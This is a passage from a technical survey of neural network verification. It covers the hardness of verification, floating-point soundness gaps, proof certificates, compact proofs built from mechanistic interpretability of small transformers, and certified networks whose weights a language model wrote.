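They assumed conditions that favoured the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They still found collisions, which also occurred with the original, unrounded networks. Under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. The Reluplex proofs remain valid, but none of the properties on its list requires the aircraft to avoid each other.

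### Why the search can explode

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Let p, q and r each be 0 for false or 1 for true. The clause "p or q or r" then has the value

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. For "not p", the network uses 1 − p. Adding up the values of all the clauses gives an output that equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true, and a few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible.

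The puzzles need many inputs, but ACAS Xu has only five, which helps. The 50 ReLUs in the first layer can cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, and each later layer can cut every piece into at most as many again. Six layers therefore produce at most 1.8 × 10³⁸ pieces, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to check one by one.

Going through the pieces takes time roughly proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of up to n ReLUs, counting the output as a layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth when the number of inputs is fixed. Both results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis,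 which holds that puzzles like the one above take exponential time. Even with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the network can be arbitrarily deep.

Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding small random noise to a network's parameters does not guarantee that exact verification is fast on average, assuming that not every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This bears on whether these hard networks are too contrived to matter, since their weights are chosen to fit together exactly and a little noise might have made them easy to verify. Noise does help the simplex method, which can be extremely slow on contrived problems but is fast on average once small random errors disturb the numbers.

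The proof encodes a puzzle with m clauses as a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's largest output is

(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false leaves unsatisfied. Even distinguishing puzzles with u = 0 from those with u of at least m/10 is NP-hard. The largest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 3m/10 for the second, so a threshold halfway between is at least m/60 away from both. Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every parameter. The total effect on the output also grows with m, but it stays below m/60 except with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). The noisy network almost always has the same answer as the original, so a verifier that was fast on noisy networks would solve the puzzle.

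The theorem rules out a guarantee that verification will be fast for every starting network, but Soltanalian does not suggest that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Three tools now decide each query about the aircraft networks in under two minutes, which suggests that some trained networks are not hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether a property holds for all weights within a given tolerance, a question that matters for analog chips because their weights are never exact. It concludes that current complete verifiers cannot answer this question.

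### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

The proofs so far treat every value as a real number, but computers round numbers, and the verifier itself may do so. Exact fractions would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so it used rounded arithmetic. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence but did not guarantee soundness.

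The network's own arithmetic is also rounded, so its results can depend on the order of operations. In float32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because rounding removes the 1 from the first sum, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed that a network can pass a complete verifier and still violate the certified property when it runs. Jia and Rinard reported a related result in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They point out that a verifier may correctly bound the output under exact arithmetic without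 bounding the output of the program people use, which rounds its calculations.

The networks in these demonstrations were designed to mislead verifiers, so they don't show how often an ordinary trained network violates a property that has been proved for it. If a proof keeps an ordinary network's output at least 0.01 below its limit, and rounding can change that output by at most 0.0001, the property also holds when the network runs. Someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier can't assume that rounding is harmless, and needs a proof that accounts for it.

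Rounding has even made it difficult to score the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance, so a proof of a property and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through the network on fixed software. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software.

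One remedy is for the verifier to include rounding in its bounds, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and adding the largest error that each of the network's own operations could introduce. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is designed to keep its bounds sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But Szász and colleagues argue that bounds require much more computation if they must hold for any order of operations on any machine. Jia and Rinard suggest either modelling the deployed arithmetic correctly or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. Float32 also causes no error if it can represent every intermediate result exactly.

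### Checking the verifier

Verifiers can have bugs, and replaying counterexamples can't reveal a false proof. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Vibecheck, which came second, had no detected errors, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Some errors may have gone undetected. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have been better than the other tools, but its score isn't enough to establish that.

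A verifier can remove this doubt by producing a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such certificates to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The certificate lists the splits and, for every final case, the multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. In the maximum network's "on" case, every multiplier is 1, because adding s = b + r, r = a − b and a ≤ 10 gives s ≤ 10, which contradicts s > 10. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. The checker only has to confirm that the splits cover every case and check the arithmetic, which it can do in exact fractions. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs.

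These certificates protect against a faulty verifier, but they describe a network that computes with real numbers. They may also describe the wrong network, because developers usually convert a trained network to another format before verifying it, and the conversion can change details such as how the network pads an image at its edges. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Users run the network and prove things about it from a single definition, and they can interpret its numbers as exact reals, 32-bit rounded values or intervals. Other verifiers can supply bounds, which Lean checks against that definition before accepting them.

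Running a network quickly on a graphics processor still relies on code outside Lean, which George and colleagues mark as unverified. A proof therefore applies to a network run this way only if that code computes what the Lean definition specifies.

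## A small transformer that picks the largest number

The verifiers for aircraft networks split cases and tighten bounds without using any explanation of what a network's parts do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an explanation makes a proof shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what procedure it follows. The network's task was to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

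The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, on 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible ones. On average, a trained network is right on 99.92% of all sequences and wrong on about 13,000. Because of these errors, nobody can prove that such a network always finds the maximum, so the researchers set out to prove lower bounds on its accuracy over all possible sequences. They used sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could still run every sequence and compare each bound with the true accuracy.

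### Splitting the output into three parts

Each network has a single attention head, no feed-forward layers and 8,320 weights. It gives its answer at the last of the four positions. Let hᵢ be the vector at position i, which is the sum of a learned vector for the number there (the token) and a learned vector for the position. The head uses four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O, and a final matrix U turns a vector into 64 scores, one per possible answer. Seen from the last position, the attention score of position i is

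sᵢ = h₄QKᵀhᵢᵀ / √32,

where 32 is the length of the vectors. Softmax turns the four scores into weights α₁, …, α₄. The head outputs the weighted sum of the vectors hᵢVO, the network adds h₄ to it, and U converts the total into answer scores. Multiplying out gives

(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢVO + h₄)U = Σᵢ αᵢ(hᵢVOU) + h₄U.

This equation is exact. The weights αᵢ, which depend on Q and K, set how much the head attends to each position. The term hᵢVOU is the list of answer scores that position i would contribute if it received all the attention. The last term, h₄U, is what the last token contributes to the scores without going through the head.

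Each vector depends only on a token and a position, so one can calculate all of this in advance. Gross and colleagues separated the effects of tokens from those of positions, which reduces the network to five tables. Three are 64 by 64: one for attention scores, one for what each attended token contributes to the answer, and one for the direct path. The other two tables are much smaller and hold the effects of position.

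### Attending to the largest token and copying it

In the attention table, the score depends almost entirely on the token being attended to and very little on the last token. It rises by an average of 1.236 for each unit increase in the attended token's value. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each extra unit multiplies the attention by e^1.236, or about 3.44.

A singular value decomposition confirms this pattern. It expresses a table as a sum of simple tables, each the product of one column and one row, ordered from largest to smallest. In the attention table, the first is about 620 times as large as the second.

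The second table copies the attended token to the output. Attending to a token t raises the score of the answer t by about 21.7 more than the score of the average other answer. Copying is unreliable only for tokens up to about 6, and 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of those tokens. The other parts of the model matter little. Average accuracy was 99.93% when the researchers set the effect of position on attention to zero. Entries in the direct-path table have a size of only about 2.5.

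In the sequence [23, 50, 7, 47], the token 47 is three below 50, so it gets e^(−3 × 1.236), or about 0.025, times as much attention as 50. The tokens 23 and 7 get practically none. After normalising, 50 has 97.6% of the attention and 47 has 2.4%. With the average copying strength, the attention on 50 puts the answer 50 ahead of 47 by 21.2, and the attention on 47 reduces this lead by 0.5. The direct path is far too weak to reverse the remaining lead of nearly 21.

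The sequence [49, 49, 50, 49] is much harder. The token 50 gets 3.44 times as much attention as each 49, but there are three 49s, so it gets only 53% of the total attention. The lead drops to about 1.5, which the direct path could reverse.

### From weights to a proved bound

These figures are averages, so they prove nothing about any network's accuracy. For their proofs, Gross and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. They also give a general argument that, for any weights this architecture could have, the number never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network and recording every step completes the proof for that network. The general argument is short and needs writing only once, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

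The argument covers all possible weights, so it can't assume that the network attends to the largest token or copies it. The program has to check how well the weights support this interpretation. If the interpretation were wrong, the program would return a looser bound, perhaps as low as 0, but the bound would still be valid.

Two programs can bound the network's accuracy without any interpretation of how it works. One always returns 0, which is a valid lower bound and takes almost no computation. The other runs the network on every sequence and returns its exact accuracy, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

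Like most of the aircraft proofs, these do not account for the difference between exact real-number arithmetic and rounded arithmetic. Gross and colleagues describe the two error bounds that would account for it, but leave calculating them to future work.

### Removing one token from the count

The first large saving comes from a property of weighted averages. Suppose a sequence contains two smaller tokens, x and y, besides its largest and last tokens. For any wrong answer, let L(x, y) be the attention head's contribution to that answer's lead over the right one. A token's contribution to L depends on its attention before normalising, p for x and q for y, and on the lead it would produce if it had all the attention, u for x and v for y. The other two positions contribute fixed amounts C and D. Leaving out position effects,

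L(x, y) = (C + pu + qv) / (D + p + q)

L(x, x) = (C + 2pu) / (D + 2p)

L(y, y) = (C + 2qv) / (D + 2q).

The numerators of L(x, x) and L(y, y) add up to twice the numerator of L(x, y), and the same is true of the denominators. So L(x, y) is a weighted average of the other two and cannot be larger than both. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases, because the last token is the same. If the network is right on [10, 10, 50, 47] and on [30, 30, 50, 47], it is also right on [10, 30, 50, 47].

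The program then has to check only sequences with at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose them, with a few possible numbers of copies for each. The program assumes the least favourable order, looks up values in the precalculated tables, and counts a sequence as correct only if all its simplified versions pass. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, after the exponent in 64³. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

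The amount of computation saved grows quickly with the length of the input. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, testing every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The same cubic strategy proved in under two minutes that such networks have an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

Random tests could support an accuracy figure closer to the true one, but only for the distribution they were drawn from. The proof bounds the accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, so reweighting the groups gives a bound for another distribution, including one that an adversary chooses.

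### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

To check fewer than 64³ cases, the program has to stop looping over the third token. This looks possible because tokens well below the maximum get so little attention that their identity hardly matters. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, a smaller token with full attention could favour a wrong answer by about 43 at worst, while the largest token typically favoured the right answer by at least 7. The smaller token's effect falls to about 13 when it is one unit below the maximum, 1.1 at three units and 0.3 at four.

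For each choice of largest token, last token and number of smaller tokens, the program therefore uses a minimum gap, typically of one to five units. If every smaller token is at least that far below the maximum, the program assumes they are the most harmful ones possible. If any is closer, it counts the sequence as wrong, as it did for about 6.9% of sequences in that network. Finding the best gaps can take longer than running every input, but the search is not part of the proof, which only has to check that the gaps work.

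The program also has to bound sums such as f(x, y) + g(y, z) without looping over all three variables. The obvious method finds the minimum of each term separately, but the two minima may occur at different values of y. Suppose f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is close to 10 when y = 0 and close to 0 when y = 1. The sum is always about 10, yet the separate minima add up to about 0. A better method moves the average of g over z into the first term. The first term is then about 10 for either value of y, and only g's small variation with z is left to bound separately. This change doubled the proved accuracy.

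| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the average | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention table approximated | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct-path tables approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

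The approximations in the last three rows avoid multiplying out some of the matrices in full. This reduces the computation needed for individual steps as networks grow, but it doesn't reduce the total here, because the program still has to calculate the whole copying table. The researchers found no good shortcut for that table.

### When leftover weights count as noise

The attention table is a product of four matrices. The program can avoid calculating it by extracting the few large, simple components of each matrix and bounding the combined effect of the remainders. In the network studied most closely, the remainders change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, before the division by √32. On the same scale, a difference of one in token value changes the score by about 7, so the remainders matter little. It is difficult to prove this with little computation.

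| How one bounds the effect of the remainders | Bound | In units of token value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some, then use the largest differences within rows | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Multiply all four and take the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Apply the row-difference bound repeatedly, without multiplying matrices | 97 | 14 |
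| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 400 |

(The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.) A bound of 400 units is useless when tokens only go up to 63.

The bounds grow because each one allows for the worst combination. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector. Multiplying four of these values assumes that the vector each matrix stretches most comes out pointing in the direction the next matrix stretches most. This alignment is very unlikely in matrices that look like random noise, as these remainders do, but a proof cannot ignore it just because it is unlikely. The same problem affects the direct path, where the proved accuracy fell to 0.0003% when the researchers bounded the remainder with singular values alone.

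Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from one part of a network to the next. If so, deeper networks would be even harder to verify, because the errors could build up through more parts. They suggest that one solution is to give up worst-case guarantees and estimate what typically happens instead.

### Does understanding shorten proofs?

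Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs need more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account gives tighter bounds. To measure understanding, they counted how many numbers from the network each proof leaves unexplained. The count is about 2³⁰ for running every input, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² to 2¹³ for the sub-cubic ones. The correlation between shorter proofs and fewer unexplained numbers is partly built in, because a proof has to go through unexplained numbers one by one.

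Their evidence about faithfulness is more independent. Some proofs replace the attention table with its single largest component, which is more accurate for some networks than for others. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter when the replacement was more accurate. In the clearest case, accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. Across all types of proof the relationship reverses, and the proofs that use the most understanding have the loosest bounds because they also discard the most detail.

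The study tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks, but both sets had limited variety. A hundred of the strategies combine the same few sub-cubic techniques, and the networks share one design and training procedure and use nearly the same mechanism.

These are toy models with one layer and no feed-forward part, and finding a maximum was already a solved problem. The researchers say they chose the simplest setting in which to ask whether formal reasoning about a network can take less computation than running every input. In this setting it can, and the advantage grows with the length of the input. Whether the approach works for larger networks remains open, and the researchers argue that this depends mostly on whether anyone can explain those networks faithfully. They also acknowledge that the proofs did not produce any really new insight into the small ones.

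### Clocks and pizzas

All 151 networks found the largest number in much the same way, but networks with similar scores can work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, a task with only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one with fixed, uniform attention. Both reached 100% accuracy and learned to place the numbers 0 to 58 around several circles. On each circle, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

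From there, according to Zhong and colleagues, the two networks proceed differently. The one with ordinary attention uses a "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier. It adds the two angles with identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

which requires multiplication, something that attention can supply. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

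The network with uniform attention uses a "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, except that a negative first factor turns it round to the opposite side. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the disc. To double the angle and remove the ambiguity, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, since ReLUs compute absolute values easily. The score for c is then about

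|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness when two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite each other on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but numbers that differ by 10 are nearly so on the circle with k = 3, where the factor is only 0.03. The same numbers are close together on the circle with k = 17, where the factor is 0.93, so a network that combines several circles can still get the sum right. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when the researchers kept only one of its circles, but was 91.4% when they kept three.

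No test that scores only the final answers can distinguish these networks, even if it covers all 3,481 inputs. Zhong and colleagues used the answer scores and their gradients. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b in the pizza network, as the formula predicts, but much less in the clock network. In the pizza network, a small change to the vector for a also had nearly the same effect as the same change to the vector for b, which was not true in the clock network. They then trained many networks with attention between uniform and ordinary. As attention moved from uniform towards ordinary, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, with perfect validation accuracy on both sides of the switch.

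Others reject this interpretation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each group of neurons responds to numbers spaced at roughly regular intervals, and together the groups narrow the possibilities to one answer. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong's team and analysed all the neurons of one frequency together. In the layer after attention, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc in both networks, the pattern produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally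 in training.

The two networks do differ measurably, so the dispute is partly about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms. But the researchers also disagreed about the mechanism, even though they had two published networks, a fully specified task and a few thousand inputs. Larger networks can form circles too. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and found that its vectors for the numbers formed a circle.

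### Using proofs to compare explanations

Compact proofs offer a way to settle some of these disagreements, because an explanation that captures how a network works should help to prove what it does. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), on a task with two conflicting published explanations. The network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. One explanation was that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. The other was that its neurons respond to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that the 120 rearrangements can be divided into.

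Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that combines parts of both. In their account, the network stores small sets of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement permutes the points in a set. To test an explanation, their program follows these steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network.
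3. It bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

Under the new explanation, the idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements symmetrically, so a single run gives the lead for every pair. As a result, the proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

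The new explanation proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 trained networks, and proved nothing for about half. The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% for every network.

When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that 45 of the networks deviated from the new explanation, for example because they lacked some of the required pairs of vectors. All 45 fitted the observations behind both older explanations, so without the failed proofs the researchers might not have noticed that anything was unexplained.

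A bound of 0% is still weak evidence against an explanation. Someone has to translate the explanation into a program, and a clumsy translation can give a bound of 0% even if the explanation is partly right. Wu and colleagues say this may have happened with the coset explanation, which does describe individual neurons correctly. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation. More common tests, which alter parts of a network and see whether its outputs change as expected, seem to be better at ruling out an explanation than confirming it. The coset explanation had passed such tests, but it also passed them on a network for which it could not be true.

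Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four methods of explaining networks using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They judged compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Jaburi also co-wrote the study on rearrangements, so this assessment is not independent.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verifiers like those used on the aircraft networks. Its algorithms look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components said to carry out one task, and prove that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In experiments on image networks, these circuits had much stronger guarantees than those found by standard methods. The proof supports the circuit as an explanation of the network but does not show that the network is correct,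 since the two can agree on every input in the region and both be wrong.

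## Networks written from a specification and certified in the arithmetic they run in

The proofs about trained transformers were loose partly because training produces some weights that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that their effects all add up in the same direction. A network whose weights someone chose deliberately need not contain such weights. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language specifications, and then set out to prove the networks correct.

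In weight-space programming, a language model receives a specification and a fixed architecture, but no training data, and writes a short Python program that sets every weight. AdderBoard contestants built their hand-coded adders in a similar way, but the only check on their derivations was a test on 10,010 sums. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted proofs about the network as it runs in float32, rather than about an idealised copy with exact arithmetic.

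### Sums that float32 gets exactly right

Float32 keeps 24 binary digits of a number, which is enough to store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly. It can also store any of these whole numbers divided by 2, 4, 8 and so on, because dividing by a power of two requires no extra digits. If every intermediate result of a calculation is one of these numbers, the computer never rounds.

Suppose a unit has inputs 3, 5 and 2, weights 0.25, −1.5 and 0.75, and a bias of 0.5. In quarters, the weights are 1, −6 and 3 and the bias is 2, so the four terms of the sum are 3, −30, 6 and 2. They add up to −19 quarters, or −4.75. Their absolute values add up to 41, so whatever order the computer adds the terms in, each partial sum is a whole number of quarters between −41 and 41, which float32 can store exactly.

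The general condition has 2²⁴ in place of 41. For each unit, write the terms as whole multiples of a suitable power of two and add up their sizes, ignoring signs. Call the total M. If M is at most 2²⁴ for every input in the domain, no product and no partial sum can be larger than that, so float32 computes the unit's sum exactly in every order. ReLUs and maxima don't round either. The outputs are again whole multiples of a known power of two, so the same argument works for the next layer. (The numbers must also stay clear of the largest and smallest that float32 can hold, which is easy for networks like these.)

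A sum with a small result can still be inexact in float32 if M exceeds the limit. For example, the float32 result of 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 depends on the order of the operations, and its M is 200,000,001, about twelve times the limit. Among the 15 networks, the largest M that the condition had to cover was about 1.3 million.

Szász and colleagues argued that bounds valid for any order of operations take much more computation. When M is small enough, every order gives the same result, so the extra computation isn't needed. But the condition assumes that every multiplication and addition uses float32 or something more precise. Some graphics processors can multiply matrices in a shorter format called TF32, and some fast methods for image networks calculate different intermediate values. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) tested 60 networks that language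 models had written to play small puzzle games. Switching part of the calculation to TF32 changed the decisions of 11 of them.

The argument also fails for weights such as 0.01. No finite binary fraction equals 0.01, so float32 stores a nearby fraction with an enormous denominator, which makes M enormous too. For two networks with such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bounded the rounding error instead. Adding n terms in any order gives an error of at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, and one can carry this error forward from layer to layer. The output of the network that reads Roman numerals stays within 0.0088 of the correct whole number, and the error would have to reach 0.5 to change the answer. The network that calculates US income tax stays within $1.90 of the 2024 schedule for every income up to $2 million. Most of that $1.90 comes from the choice to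 include a bias of −30 that another term of +30 cancels.

### Ten quadrillion card numbers

The Luhn rule catches mistyped payment-card numbers. In a 16-digit number, one doubles every other digit, starting with the first, and replaces any result above 9 with the sum of its two digits. The sum of all 16 values must be divisible by 10. There are 10¹⁶ possible numbers, so running the network on all of them is impractical.

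The written network has ten inputs for each of the number's 16 positions. The input for the digit in that position is 1 and the other nine are 0. These 160 inputs feed 192 ReLUs, which feed two outputs, "valid" and "invalid". The certifying program goes through the number digit by digit and tracks how much each digit adds to the input of every ReLU.

Suppose a number begins with 18. The 1 doubles to 2, and the running total is 2 + 8 = 10. A number that begins with 91 also reaches 10, because 9 doubles to 18, whose digits add to 9, and 9 + 1 = 10. If two beginnings have added the same amounts to every ReLU and their totals have the same remainder on division by 10, then appending the same digits to either gives the same network output and the same Luhn result. The program therefore uses dynamic programming and keeps only one of them.

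The saving depends on the weights. In this network, all the working ReLUs share one set of input weights and differ only in their biases, so each receives the running total plus a constant. Sixteen values between 0 and 9 can add up to any integer from 0 to 144, so there are 145 possible final states. In 0.11 seconds, the program checks the network's answer for all 145, which covers all 10¹⁶ numbers. M is at most 44,405. If the ReLUs had unrelated weights, as they usually do after training, hardly any two beginnings would match and the saving would be lost.

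ReLUs can pick out a single total. For whole numbers S and k,

ReLU(S − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(S − k) + ReLU(S − k − 1)

is 1 if S = k and 0 otherwise. A row of such bumps at 0, 10, 20 and so on recognises the multiples of 10. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues later asked for networks for ten invented check-digit schemes, all ten used rows of bumps like these.

### Distances in a graph of any size

A second network finds shortest distances in a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each edge has a whole-number length from 1 to 5. The network has 177 weights, only 11 of which are nonzero.

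Every node holds a number c, its closeness to the source. The source starts at 4,096 and every other node at 0. In each round, a node takes each neighbour's closeness, subtracts the length of the edge between them, and keeps the largest result, m. It then replaces c by

ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c),

which is max(c, m) because c is never negative. After the last round, the network gives 4,096 − c as the distance.

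For example, suppose an edge of length 5 joins the source to X, one of length 2 joins the source to Y, and one of length 1 joins X to Y. After one round, X holds 4,091 and Y holds 4,094. In the next round, X receives 4,094 − 1 = 4,093 from Y, which replaces 4,091 because it is larger. The shortest distance from the source to X is therefore 3, by way of Y.

The certificate combines a finite check with an induction. The check confirms that the network's update equals max(c, m) for every whole number c from 0 to 4,096 and every m from −5 to 4,096, about 16.8 million pairs. The induction shows that after t rounds each node holds

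max(0, 4,096 − d),

where d is the length of its shortest path from the source with at most t edges. This is true at the start, when only the source has such a path. If it is true after t rounds, then each neighbour offers 4,096 minus the length of the best path through that neighbour, and taking the largest offer gives the best path with at most t + 1 edges. A shortest path never needs to visit a node twice, so in a graph with N nodes, N − 1 rounds are enough. M is at most 8,197, whatever the size of the graph.

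The proof also shows where the network fails. Closeness can't fall below 0, so the network reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096. It had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but a shortest path in those graphs has at most 199 edges and a length of at most 995, so none of those tests could have exposed the limit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly calculated in advance that the first wrong answer would come at distance 4,097 on a chain of edges of length 1, and at the 820th edge, where the distance is 4,100, on a chain of edges of length 5. In 16-bit arithmetic, the network is wrong from the first edge of the chain with edges of length 5, because the format cannot store 4,091.

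Similar arguments cover two other networks. Checking 80 local situations certifies the maze network on grids of every size, for up to about 1.39 million rounds. A network that finds genes in DNA can reach only three internal states, and checking all 192 transitions between them certifies it for sequences of any length.

### Every date in eight centuries

A program checked the day-of-week network on every date in its domain, 1600 to 2399. It evaluated all of these roughly 292,000 dates in whole-number arithmetic in 8 seconds. M is below 2²⁴, so the result also holds in float32.

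As first written, the network got every date wrong by one day because the language model had recalled a constant as 4 instead of 5. A single test would have revealed this without a proof. After the researchers corrected the constant, the check found no errors.

Knowing the weights can reduce the number of inputs that need checking. Another network chooses one of eight outgoing ports for a data packet from its 32-bit address, so it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. But all the weights on 12 of the address bits are zero, and the correct port under the specification doesn't depend on those bits either. Checking all 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of the other 20 bits therefore covers every address.

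### Twelve of fifteen, and thirty new specifications

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of the 15 networks as exact, including the day-of-week network after its correction.

| Network | Domain | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 327,680 inputs | Run every input | 4.5 s |
| Day of week | Dates from 1600 to 2399 | Run every date | 8 s |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 3,999 | Run every numeral, bound the rounding | 0.2 s |
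| Tic-tac-toe | All games; the network must never lose | Play every game | under 2 s |
| Packet routing | 2³² addresses | Run 2²⁰ patterns | 23 s |
| Luhn rule | 10¹⁶ card numbers | Dynamic programming | 0.1 s |
| Sudoku checker | 9⁸¹ filled grids | Compare the weights with a proved template | under 1 s |
| Chess: is the king in check? | Boards with one white king and the kings apart | SMT solver | 63 s |
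| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | Neutral molecules of six elements | Compare the weights with a proved template | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | Graphs of any size, distances up to 4,096 | Local check and induction | 2 s |
| Maze distances | Grids of any size | Local check and induction | under 1 s |
| Gene finder | DNA of any length | Check every reachable state | under 1 s |

The thirteenth is the tax network, which has a proved bound of $1.90. The last two decode noisy signals and detect motion in random dots. The noise prevents any network from always being right on these tasks, so the researchers compared the two with the best possible statistical rule and found them almost as good.

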